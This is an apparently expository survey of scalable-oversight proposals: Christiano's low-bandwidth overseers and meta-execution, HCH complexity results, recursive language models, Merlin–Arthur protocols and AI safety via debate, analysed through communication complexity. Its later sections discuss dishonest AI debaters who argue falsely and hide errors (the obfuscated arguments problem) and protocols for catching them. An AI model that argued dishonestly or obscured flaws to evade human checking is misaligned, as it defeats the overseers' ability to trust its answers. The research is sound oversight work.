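Christiano measures simplicity by imagining a well-meaning person who produces queries at random, by any method they like. The complexity of a query Q is −log₂ μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that the person produces Q. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore has a complexity of ten bits. Half of the time, the person draws a query and then picks one of the questions that would arise in answering it, so common subquestions count as simple. For example, "When did it happen?" arises when someone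 asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If a question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as nobody who saw only that part could guess the whole with a probability above 1 in 32. Christiano expects somebody to find a better definition.

He then estimates how many random queries people could check for attacks. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. He suspects that people searching deliberately for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. That makes it feasible to test whether 10⁸ random queries contain an attack. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attacks and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

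William Saunders, who wrote an analysis of the approach, reads these figures as the sizes of input sets. The two readings are consistent. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸. A worker who accepts only queries this simple therefore has at most 10⁸ possible inputs. Identifying one of them takes about 27 bits, or two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. With 10³⁰ possible inputs, it takes about 100 bits, or about seven words. The limit covers everything the worker sees, including the answers to its own subquestions.

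Saunders calls this worker a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of the input as they can.

### Could a lookup table do the work?

If a worker has a fixed set of possible inputs, somebody can write down in advance what the worker would do with each. A thousand people, each filling in one entry a minute, would finish a table of 10⁸ entries in about ten months of full-time work. The table can then replace the worker. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many table lookups could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

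Christiano accepts that these workers lose some abilities, such as translating a sentence well when nobody sees all of it. He asks whether this "impoverished overseer" is still universal, meaning that large enough groups of them could become arbitrarily smart instead of getting stuck. A lack of knowledge needn't prevent this, because the group can learn to use outside sources, including human experts. If the overseer is universal, the table is a small core from which workers can build more sophisticated reasoning. If the approach works well, Christiano thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will explicitly understand this core. Otherwise, he expects a messy core that a system has learned from people.

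Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood it this way. People rely on judgement that they can't put into words, and they often need to see a whole task to use it. Low-bandwidth overseers can't see the whole task, so somebody has to work out the reasoning explicitly beforehand. A bad split of the task can also cause harm even if every worker means well. In one of Christiano's examples, the group first asks what the user wants and then which behaviour is best by those values. If the first answer is only approximately right, the group optimises for the wrong thing.

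### Meta-execution

Christiano's procedure for keeping the pieces small is called meta-execution. Its basic object is the message, a text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents (his word for the workers). A long document becomes a tree of messages. The top one might read "a text consisting of [red] followed by [blue]", where each coloured label points to half of the document.

1. The system builds a tree of messages that represents the question "what should be done?" and shows an agent only the top message.
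2. The agent chooses an operation. It can follow a pointer and read what is there, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked.
3. A message can include pointers that the sender has never followed. An agent can ask for the smallest element of the list [purple] without having seen any of the list.
4. The agent that receives the message has the same operations and opens only what it needs.
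5. When the first agent replies, the system turns the reply into an output by asking further small questions. It asks for the first character of the answer, then for the rest, and can break these questions down until each has a yes-or-no answer.

The first agent might have a budget of 10⁹ operations. Each look or message uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must give the recipient part of its budget. The recipient can return what it doesn't use.

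Nobody can change a message once it exists. An agent that asks for a sorted version of [purple] gets a pointer to a new list, [black], while [purple] stays as it was. Agents don't change either. If someone asks agent A a question, the system keeps A as it was and creates a second agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. Christiano argues that if objects could change, agents would need to know who else was using each object and what they expected of it, and these rules differ from program to program. With fixed objects, an agent only has to give a good answer to the question it was asked.

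### How a pointer gets past the cut

Shifted inner product needs large messages under every even split of the input, so it is a good test of what pointers can do. The input is two million-bit strings, [red] and [blue], and a number, [green]. The task is to rotate [blue] by [green] positions and determine whether the number of positions where both strings have a one is odd.

1. The top worker opens only [green] and finds the shift, say 4,711.
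2. It asks one worker about positions 1 to 500,000 and another about the remaining positions, and gives both the shift and the pointers to the two strings. They split their ranges in the same way. After 20 levels, each worker has at most one position.
3. The worker for position 12 opens position 12 of [red] and position 4,723 of [blue], and replies "odd" if both are ones and "even" otherwise.
4. Each worker above receives two such replies and passes on "odd" if exactly one of them is "odd".

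Every reply is one bit. A question contains three 20-bit numbers (the two ends of the range and the shift) and the short names of the pointers. If 60 bits are too many for one worker to see, the numbers can be pointers too, and the worker can read them digit by digit.

The earlier proof showed that if each worker's part of the input is fixed in advance, some link must carry about 111,000 bits. In this tree, the links just below the top worker carry fewer than 100 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the workers' parts aren't fixed in advance. In any single run, only one worker reads each position, but the shift determines which half of [blue] goes to which side, so we can't decide in advance which bits to give to Alice and which to Bob.

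Pointers replace one very long message with about two million tiny reads, but the total traffic doesn't shrink. Suppose [red] is on one computer and [blue] is on another, and we count every bit that workers fetch from either machine. The two machines are in the position of Alice and Bob in the ordinary inner product problem, so workers must still fetch about a million bits.

### A relay with five states

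In this example, the question splits naturally into independent positions. A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1989 covers a much larger class of problems, and it is the best mathematical support for Christiano's view. It concerns a line of workers who pass along one of five states, which takes at most three bits. Each worker receives the state, reads one bit of the input, changes the state according to that bit, and passes it on. The instructions for who reads which bit are fixed in advance, but several workers may read the same one. Barrington showed that if a circuit of two-input gates computes a function in d levels, a relay of this kind computes it in at most

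4^d steps.

The main difficulty is computing the AND of two bits, a and b, without anyone having to remember a while somebody reads b. Barrington's solution has four workers and two ways of shuffling the states:

- Shuffle γ moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1.
- Shuffle δ moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1.

The first worker applies γ if a is one, and the second applies δ if b is one. The third reads a again and undoes γ if a is one, and the fourth reads b again and undoes δ if b is one. A worker who reads a zero passes the state on unchanged. Starting from state 1, the relay runs as follows:

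| a | b | After worker 1 | After worker 2 | After worker 3 | After worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If either bit is zero, each shuffle is undone before another occurs, and the state returns to 1. If both bits are one, the shuffles don't cancel, because applying γ and then δ isn't the same as applying δ and then γ. The relay then ends in state 3. Mathematicians call this combination of two operations and their inverses a commutator.

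The same thing happens from any starting state. If both bits are ones, the four workers together move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, and otherwise they change nothing. This is a cycle through all five states, so the four workers act like a single worker who reads "a AND b" and shuffles if it is one. To compute a deeper circuit, we can therefore replace each worker with a relay for a smaller circuit. That relay may produce the wrong cycle, but renaming the states turns any cycle of five into any other without lengthening the relay.

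A NOT gate adds no steps either. The relay applies the reverse cycle if the answer is one, and the last worker then always applies the forward cycle. The two cancel if the answer is one, and the forward cycle remains if it is zero. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOTs on its inputs and output. Each level of gates therefore makes the relay at most four times as long, so d levels need at most 4^d steps.

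For a circuit with ten levels, the relay has at most about a million steps. If the number of levels is a fixed multiple of log n, the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, so relays of that length can compute everything in NC¹. This includes the majority of a million bits, which a relay can compute by passing on at most three bits at each step, although a running count would take 20.

Suppose that Alice holds half of the input and Bob the other half, and that the relay goes back and forth between them. The cut inequality still applies. Since each handover carries at most three bits, computing the inner product of million-bit strings takes at least about 333,000 handovers. Small messages are enough only because there can be so many of them, which can mean many steps and many errors.

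A relay worker also fits easily within Saunders's limits, and a small lookup table could do its job. The worker sees one of five states, one input bit, and instructions that give a rearrangement of the states for each value of the bit. There are 120 ways to rearrange five states, so the worker faces at most 5 × 2 × 120 × 120 = 144,000 different situations, far fewer than 10⁸.

The theorem doesn't settle whether low-bandwidth overseers are universal. Someone must know a circuit for the problem before writing the instructions, and nobody knows one for judging an economic policy. Conversely, a relay with a fixed number of states and length polynomial in n can compute nothing outside NC¹. If some problems in P lie outside NC¹, as most researchers suspect, workers need more than this relay to solve them.

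### When several workers can see the same input

In communication complexity, the number-on-the-forehead model describes workers whose views overlap. The input has k parts, and each of k players has one part written on their forehead, so each player can see every part except their own. The players write messages on a board that all of them can read, and communication is measured by the total number of bits they write.

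Overlap can greatly reduce communication. Suppose three players have long strings on their foreheads and want to know whether all three are the same. The player wearing the third string sees the first two and writes whether they match. The player wearing the first string does the same for the other two. These two bits always give the right answer, however long the strings are. Two people who each see only their own string need n bits to determine with certainty whether their n-bit strings are equal.

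Podolskii and Sherstov (2017), in *Inner Product and Set Disjointness*, explain that any other way of giving the k parts to k players makes the players weaker, unless one of them sees everything. A large lower bound in this model would therefore also apply to teams in which every worker misses at least one part. Such a bound would be the natural way to show that rereading doesn't help.

The known bounds shrink quickly as the number of players grows. For k players with n bits each, the strongest bound that Podolskii and Sherstov report for a specific function is on the order of n/2^k, which Babai, Nisan and Szegedy had proved almost thirty years earlier. With a million bits per player, and ignoring constants, this is about 1,000 bits for ten players and one bit for 20. Once k reaches log n, the bound becomes trivial. *Exponential Separation of Quantum and Classical One-Way Numbers-on-Forehead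 Communication* (2026) still relies on a bound on the order of n/2^k for one part of its problem.

For some functions, the bounds fade because the problem really does become easy. In the version of inner product for k players, the question is whether all k strings have a one at an odd number of positions. Vince Grolmusz found a method that needs on the order of k · ⌈n/2^k⌉ bits, or about 20 bits for 20 players with a million bits each, again leaving constants aside. Podolskii and Sherstov determined the randomised cost of inner product and disjointness, up to a constant factor, whenever k is at least log n. It is

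1 + log n / log(1 + k/log n),

which is about log n when there are log n players and becomes constant once k grows as a fixed power of n. To prove the lower bound, they used the fact that if only about log n bits appear on the board, at most about log n players can have written anything. They could then ignore the silent players and apply the older bounds to the rest.

Almost every function, however, requires at least n − 5 bits of communication, no matter how many players there are, and n + 1 bits are always enough. So overlapping views don't greatly reduce communication in general. Researchers have found it very hard to identify a specific function that still requires a lot of communication when there are many players. Podolskii and Sherstov constructed one that needs about (log n)/3 bits for any number of players, but that is only about six bits when there are a million bits per player.

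A stronger bound would also prove a limit on circuits. According to *Simultaneous Multiparty Communication Complexity of Composed Functions* (2017), the bound need only cover players who all write their messages at the same time. If the number of players is a fixed power of log n, and they need more bits than any fixed power of log n to compute some function, that function lies outside ACC⁰. ACC⁰ is the class AC⁰ with extra gates that test whether the number of ones is divisible by some fixed number. Researchers call the difficulty of proving such a bound the log n barrier.

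The lack of bounds is only weak evidence that small workers can do well by rereading, because with 20 players, each sees 95 per cent of the input, whereas a low-bandwidth overseer sees a few words. Limiting how much each worker can read still produces bounds. For example, the minimum tree depth for parity is the same with or without pointers.

### What an ideal HCH tree could solve

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked out which problems HCH could solve under ideal conditions. He assumed that the person can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and can consult the model during training. He also assumed that training succeeds perfectly, so the model answers every question exactly as the person would with the model's help. Under these assumptions, HCH can solve a class of problems if, for each problem in it, the person has a strategy that makes the model always answer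 correctly.

Hubinger considered HCH with and without pointers. In the version without them, which researchers call weak HCH, people can exchange only texts whose length is at most a fixed power of n. He first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that is at most a fixed power of n. He later improved this to EXP, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in a power of n.

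The proof has people ask about single steps in a long computation. 30 digits are enough to specify any of 10³⁰ steps, so the question "what is the machine doing at step i?" stays short even when i is huge. To answer it, a person needs to know what the machine was doing one step earlier and what was written in its memory next to the place it was reading. Those questions are also short, and other people answer them by asking about the step before. A person asked about step 0 knows the answer from how the machine starts.

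In strong HCH, where messages can contain pointers, the tree can solve any problem in R, the class of problems a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory. To simulate a Turing machine, each person receives the machine's state, the symbol it is reading, and pointers to the memory on the left and right, then carries out one step and passes the result on. The memory can grow to any size because nobody has to read more than a few symbols of it.

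These results are weak evidence that small messages are enough. In both proofs, every question contains a copy of the whole problem. People on both sides of any cut therefore hold the entire input, and the cut inequality imposes no limit. A worker who sees only 27 to 100 bits couldn't read such a question. A pointer could replace the copy, but the worker would then need many steps to read the problem piece by piece.

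Commenters also questioned the assumptions. One noted that people can't multiply a trillion numbers, although the problem is in P. Another argued that no physical machine could behave like the ideal model on problems this hard, so safety arguments about the ideal model don't show that real models are safe. Hubinger agreed that these arguments don't necessarily apply to real models, and said researchers also need guarantees that hold for models that fall short of the ideal. He regards the complexity classes as something like analogies that indicate how powerful each proposal is in theory.

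*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proved a similar result for transformers. Its model can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. If the context length is a fixed power of n, a model that writes everything into one context is confined to P, while one that can call itself to any depth reaches EXP. With a fixed maximum depth, the recursive model is only guaranteed to reach PSPACE, which a single context can also reach by summarising earlier text. The paper also showed that no program built around the model can go beyond EXP with the same context length. Strong HCH can go beyond EXP because its pointers refer to stored objects that are larger than any context.

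Yang and colleagues point out that recursion saves working memory but doesn't shorten the input each call has to read. In their construction, every context holds the full input and a few numbers that mark a place in the computation. They trained small transformers to decide whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. The recursive model examined each possible position in a separate call, which returned only "win" or "lose". It reproduced the correct search for 91.8 per cent of new positions, compared with 73.4 per cent for a model that wrote out all its reasoning in one context. On searches longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5 and 1.0 per cent. One-word answers worked well here, but each call had the whole board in its context. For a long document, the model needs a way to fetch the relevant parts.

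### Language models that read by reference

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to do this. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment and never puts the whole prompt in the main model's context. The main model initially receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that prints a passage, searches for a word, or cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each. The code stores the results in other variables, and the main model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints. The main model stores its answer in a variable called Final.

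The variable is a pointer in Christiano's sense. The model can pass a million words to a loop without reading them, just as an agent can send [purple] to another agent. An ordinary agent that can call assistants has to write out each request, which limits how many it can make, whereas a loop can make one call for every line of the input or even every pair of lines.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires combining information from a few of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every line of a long list and then answer a question about the whole list. In OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The scores below are out of 100.

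| | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 given the whole prompt | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Calls to a plain model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Calls nested up to three deep | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Access by reference alone was nearly enough for finding a few documents. With calls to a plain model, each question cost 99 cents on average, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The model calls mattered more on the two OOLONG tasks, where code alone can't classify the lines and has to rely on keywords.

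None of these tasks is hard in the way inner product is. Only a few documents matter in BrowseComp-Plus, and a line in OOLONG matters mainly for its category, which takes a few bits to report. So the results show that models can use pointers well, but not that they can avoid large messages on problems where no short summary exists.

Deeper trees don't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 when calls could make their own calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to programming errors that spread through the calls. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the system with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level reduced it. Using the system for simple searches also reduced accuracy.

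Models can learn to get better at splitting tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained recursive systems only on short tasks and found that they often did well on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The main model could reuse nearly the same program, and each call still received a piece of text short enough to handle. When the same model was trained to read the whole text directly, what it learned transferred less well to longer tasks.

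On eight harder sets of tasks, short-task training helped less. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 points when it read the text directly and 46.1 as an untrained recursive model. Training on the short tasks raised the recursive model's average only to 48.5. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then studied separate examples from each set, found a program that would solve them, and built artificial tasks solvable by the same program. After training on solutions to these tasks, the recursive model averaged 58.5. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger model find the right way to split each kind of task.

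The trained model also delegated in 97 per cent of its runs, up from 43 per cent, and the main model read about 44,000 tokens per run instead of 263,000. Even 44,000 tokens is thousands of times what a low-bandwidth overseer may see at once, so the system tests reading by reference but not very small messages.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the trained model four tasks in a row, revealing each one only after the model had solved the one before. When the main model worked through the tasks itself, it solved all four in 55.2 per cent of cases. A hint to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy lowered the rate to 47.2 per cent. Training on examples of such handovers raised it to 77.5 per cent.

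## The view that checking an answer needs less communication than finding it

Alice and Bob need to exchange about n bits to find out whether their calendars of n hours share a free hour, even if they flip coins. But if a secretary who has seen both calendars suggests an hour, each can check it in their own calendar and tell the other in one bit whether it is free. With 1,048,576 hours, the suggestion takes 20 bits. They don't need to trust the secretary, because checking the hour would expose a false suggestion. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi call this problem, known as disjointness, the "quintessential hard-to-find but easy-to-recognize problem" of communication complexity.

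The second main reply to the lower bounds is that checking an answer needs less communication than finding it. Pointers let limited workers read more of the input, whereas this reply gives the workers an easier job. A powerful AI system, called the prover, sees the whole input and proposes an answer with evidence, and the workers only check it. Since the workers don't trust the prover, every right answer must have evidence that convinces them, and no evidence may convince them of a wrong one.

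### Certificates

In a nondeterministic protocol, the prover sends one message, called a certificate. Alice and Bob then talk and either accept or reject. At least one certificate must make them accept if the right answer is "yes", and no certificate may do so if it is "no". The total communication includes both the certificate and the conversation.

As in ordinary protocols, the inputs that share an accepted certificate and a conversation form a rectangle. But several certificates may work for the same input, so the rectangles can overlap. Klauck's *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* gives the exact number of bits needed as log₂, rounded up, of the smallest number of rectangles that together cover every "yes" cell and no "no" cell. For the question "is there a shared free hour?", n rectangles are enough, one for each hour.

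Proving the opposite, that there is no shared free hour, requires a certificate about as long as a calendar. No two of the 2ⁿ cases in the fooling set for disjointness can be in the same rectangle, so the certificate must be at least n bits long. Software reviewers face a similar difficulty, because they can prove that a program has a bug by pointing to the line, but they can't prove that it has no bugs this way.

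Inner product mod 2 is hard to certify whether the answer is 0 or 1. No uniform rectangle has more than 2ⁿ cells, and each answer fills about half of the table's 4ⁿ cells. Covering either half therefore takes at least about 2ⁿ⁻¹ rectangles, so a certificate needs at least n − 1 bits.

### One message from Merlin

Letting Alice and Bob flip coins makes certificates much more useful. *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* (Klauck, 2011) defines a Merlin–Arthur protocol, in which the prover is called Merlin and Alice and Bob together play Arthur. Merlin sees both strings and sends a message. Alice and Bob then flip shared coins, which Merlin couldn't foresee, and talk. If the claim is true, some message must make them accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no message may make them accept with probability above 1/3. The total communication is the length of Merlin's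 message plus the length of the conversation. If the message didn't count, Merlin could send Alice a copy of Bob's string, she could confirm it with a short fingerprint, and every problem would take only a few bits.

In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson found a protocol for disjointness and inner product that uses on the order of √n log n bits. It counts the positions where both strings have a one. The sets are disjoint if the count is zero, and the inner product is odd if the count is odd.

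1. Alice arranges her n bits in a square with √n rows and √n columns, and Bob does the same with his.
2. They agree on a prime number q between n and 2n, and from here on keep only remainders after division by q. For each row, exactly one polynomial of degree at most √n − 1 takes the row's values at columns 1 to √n. The polynomial also has values at other columns, so each row now extends to q columns.
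3. For any column c, let s(c) be the sum, over all rows, of Alice's value times Bob's value. In an original column, s(c) counts the shared ones. The values s(1) to s(√n) therefore add up to the total. The function s is itself a polynomial, of degree at most 2(√n − 1).
4. Merlin sends Alice the coefficients of a polynomial that he says is s, and she computes the total from it.
5. Bob picks one of the q columns at random and sends Alice its number and his √n values there. She multiplies them by her own values, adds the products, and checks the result against Merlin's polynomial.

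Suppose Alice has 1001 and Bob has 1011. Alice's rows are 10 and 01, and Bob's are 10 and 11. Two values determine a straight line, so Alice's rows become 2 − c and c − 1, and Bob's become 2 − c and the constant 1. This gives

s(c) = (2 − c)² + (c − 1) = c² − 3c + 3,

which is 1 in both original columns, so the strings share two ones. If Merlin wants Alice to believe that they share only one, he might send 2 − c, which gives 1 and 0. Take q = 7 and suppose Bob picks column 5. Bob's values there are 4 and 1, and Alice's are 4 and 4. The products add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 6, while Merlin's polynomial gives 4. Merlin's lie would have survived only if Bob had picked column 1.

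In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d = 2(√n − 1) agree in at most d columns. With n = 1,048,576 positions, the square has 1,024 columns, and a false polynomial passes with probability at most about 1 in 500. Merlin sends 2,047 numbers and Bob sends 1,025, each 21 bits long, for a total of 64,512 bits instead of about a million.

The grid needn't be square. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) shows how to shorten one message by lengthening the other. It uses T groups of positions, so that Merlin sends on the order of (n/T) log n bits and Bob sends on the order of T log n. With 64 rows in the example, Bob sends only about 1,400 bits, but Alice has to read nearly 700,000 from Merlin, which doesn't help a worker with a small reading limit.

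### Why one message is not enough

Klauck had already proved that Merlin–Arthur protocols for disjointness need at least on the order of √n bits of communication. Klauck's 2011 paper proves the same lower bound for inner product mod 2, even if Merlin may send a quantum state. *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product* (2018) lowered the upper bound to the order of √(n log n log log n), which is close to the lower bound.

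For inner product and ordinary messages, a simplified version of the argument goes like this.

1. Suppose Merlin's message has a bits and the conversation has c bits. Alice and Bob repeat the conversation with fresh coins but the same message until the chance of accepting a false claim is far below 2^(−a). This takes on the order of a repetitions, or a · c bits.
2. Now remove Merlin and choose his message by coin flips. It is a good one with probability at least 2^(−a), so Alice and Bob still accept true claims more often than false ones.
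3. Their advantage over guessing is tiny, but discrepancy limits even tiny advantages. By the count used earlier for inner product, an advantage of about 2^(−a) takes about n − 2a bits.
4. So a · c is at least on the order of n, and a + c is at least on the order of √n.

For a million positions, √n is 1,000, so one untrusted message can greatly reduce the communication, but not to the 20 bits that prove a shared free hour.

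Questioning Merlin for more rounds reduces the communication further. If Alice may send him a random challenge and get a second message, the communication falls to the order of n^(1/3) log n, according to Aaronson and Wigderson. With another exchange it is n^(1/4) log n, and with no limit on the number of exchanges it falls to log n log log n. So Alice and Bob need very little communication to check an inner product with a single untrusted prover, provided they can keep questioning him.

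Inner product is unusual, though, because most functions still need on the order of n bits. Aaronson and Wigderson show this by counting the Merlin–Arthur protocols that use little communication, which are far too few to cover all functions. Their method works on inner product because it is a sum of products, and it extends to polynomials of low degree, but nobody can write down a polynomial for whether a clause in a contract is fair. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. They address this by adding a second prover who argues against the first.

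### A debate about a million pairs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. For example, if both debaters have read all 1,048,576 pairs of bits in an inner product mod 2 problem, the judge may need to see very little of the input.

1. The first debater claims that the number of pairs with two ones is, say, even.
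2. The same debater states whether this number is odd or even in each half of the pairs. The two statements must be consistent with the claim.
3. The opponent picks the half to dispute, and the first debater splits that half in the same way.
4. After 20 steps, one pair is left. The judge looks at its two bits.

If the first claim is false, exactly one of the two statements about the halves is false as well, because two false ones would cancel out. An opponent who can compute the parities picks the false one every time, so the last claim is a false statement about a single pair. If the first claim is true, the first debater can tell the truth at every step and wins whatever the opponent picks. With eight pairs, Alice's string 11010110 and Bob's string 10110101, the right answer is "odd". A debater who claims "even" might lose like this:

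| Pairs in dispute | Claims for the two halves | Truth | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | even, even | even, odd | 5–8 |
| 5–8 | even, even | odd, even | 5–6 |
| 5–6 | even, even | even, odd | 6 |

The judge looks at pair 6, finds two ones, and decides against the first debater.

With 1,048,576 pairs, the whole debate takes 61 bits, one for the opening claim and three for each of the 20 steps. The lower bound for inner product doesn't forbid this, because it applies to parties who each see only half of the input, and the debaters see all of it. A tree of workers would visit every pair, while the debate follows only the path down the same tree that the opponent chooses.

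### The image game

Christiano used a similar game to argue that workers who each see very little could still classify an image. The game is based on an idea of Geoffrey Irving's, and Christiano had played three rounds of it. Two debaters see a picture and try to convince a judge of what it shows. One might say it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily. He takes this as strong evidence that a tree of limited workers could also classify the image, by following the same claims upwards from the pixels.

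Three games among people who know the idea are weak evidence. The judge also has to know what a cat's ear looks like, and can't learn that from any pixel.

Irving and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. According to OpenAI, the judge was a program that saw only the few pixels that the debaters, who saw the whole picture, took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not lying.

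### How far debate reaches

The range of questions a judge can settle through debate depends on the number of turns. With one adviser who can only offer evidence, a judge with limited time can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains that a single rebuttal adds questions such as whether some plan withstands every objection. Irving and colleagues proved that with many turns and optimal play, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

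The halving method also explains this result. Suppose a debater claims that a machine reaches a certain state after 10³⁰ steps. The debater describes the machine's state halfway through, and the opponent picks the half that contains an error. After about 100 halvings, the dispute concerns a single step, which the judge can check. The class is PSPACE because each description has to be short enough to write down.

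An honest debater may have to carry out 10³⁰ steps to know the state halfway through a computation, which no real system can do. Doubly-efficient debate removes this requirement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider tasks that take T steps, where some steps depend on human judgement. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all the reasoning and the other points to a faulty step. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the judge asks people for a fixed number of judgements, however large T is. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and a further version allows for people who answer the same question differently on different days.

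### How many bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a function f as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, in the worst case, to decide a debate about f(x). The judge may inspect bits of the input and of the debaters' messages, and choose each one after seeing the last. The debaters have unlimited ability and may write as much as they like. The paper proves that:

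- If f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits. A judge who inspects ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different places over all possible debates, and each input bit must be among them.
- If a circuit with d levels of two-input gates computes f, d + 1 bits are enough. The debaters walk down from the top gate as in the Karchmer–Wigderson game, and the judge reads their d choices and the input bit where they stop.
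- If a circuit with m gates computes f, log₂ m + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name and three values.
- The functions for which on the order of log n bits are enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n.
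- A judge who flips coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits when f depends on all its input.

The inner product of 1,048,576 pairs depends on 2²¹ bits, and a circuit with just under 2²¹ gates computes it. The judge must therefore inspect at least 21 bits and never needs more than 24. Even 24 bits is fewer than the 27 that Christiano considers fairly safe for a low-bandwidth overseer.

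For a million-bit input, the requirement is at least around 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give that figure however complex the problem, but for a circuit with n³ gates, the theorem guarantees only that 63 bits are enough, which is still very few.

Proving that some function needs many more bits would be hard, because it would also prove a large lower bound on circuit size. If a judge must read log₂ n + 6 bits for a function, every circuit for that function has at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best lower bound for an explicit function was about 5n gates. The newer bound for checking whether all items in a list are different is higher, but it doesn't show how much a judge must read, because a function that needs large circuits may still have a short debate.

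### When the honest debater cannot find the mistake

An opponent who can't compute the parities has to pick halves at random, and has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of catching a false claim about 1,048,576 pairs. This hardly matters for inner product, which is easy to compute. But on harder questions, a dishonest debater may be able to make a long argument with a mistake that an equally able opponent can't find. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and doubly-efficient debate doesn't solve it in general. It needs only one human judgement for a claim that splits repeatedly into subclaims, but the debaters' work can grow with the size of the whole tree of subclaims.

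One reply, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), is to have the second debater estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, so that it doesn't have to identify the false one. The method works if small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. But its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the second debater's winning strategy may depend on what the first debater does.

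Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove a stronger result for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and catch her in a lie more than a quarter of the time, without knowing in advance which papers are bad. If she says only 50 support the claim, a single bad paper may overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

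The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

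The debate continues in the same way on the subclaim that Bob picked. After d levels, a person judges the last one, and a false opening claim fails with probability at least

ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so about 300 debates catch a liar with 99 per cent probability. The full tree has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that, even with help from an honest opponent, the checker needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements if it can learn about human judgement only by asking and the questions at the bottom are all different.

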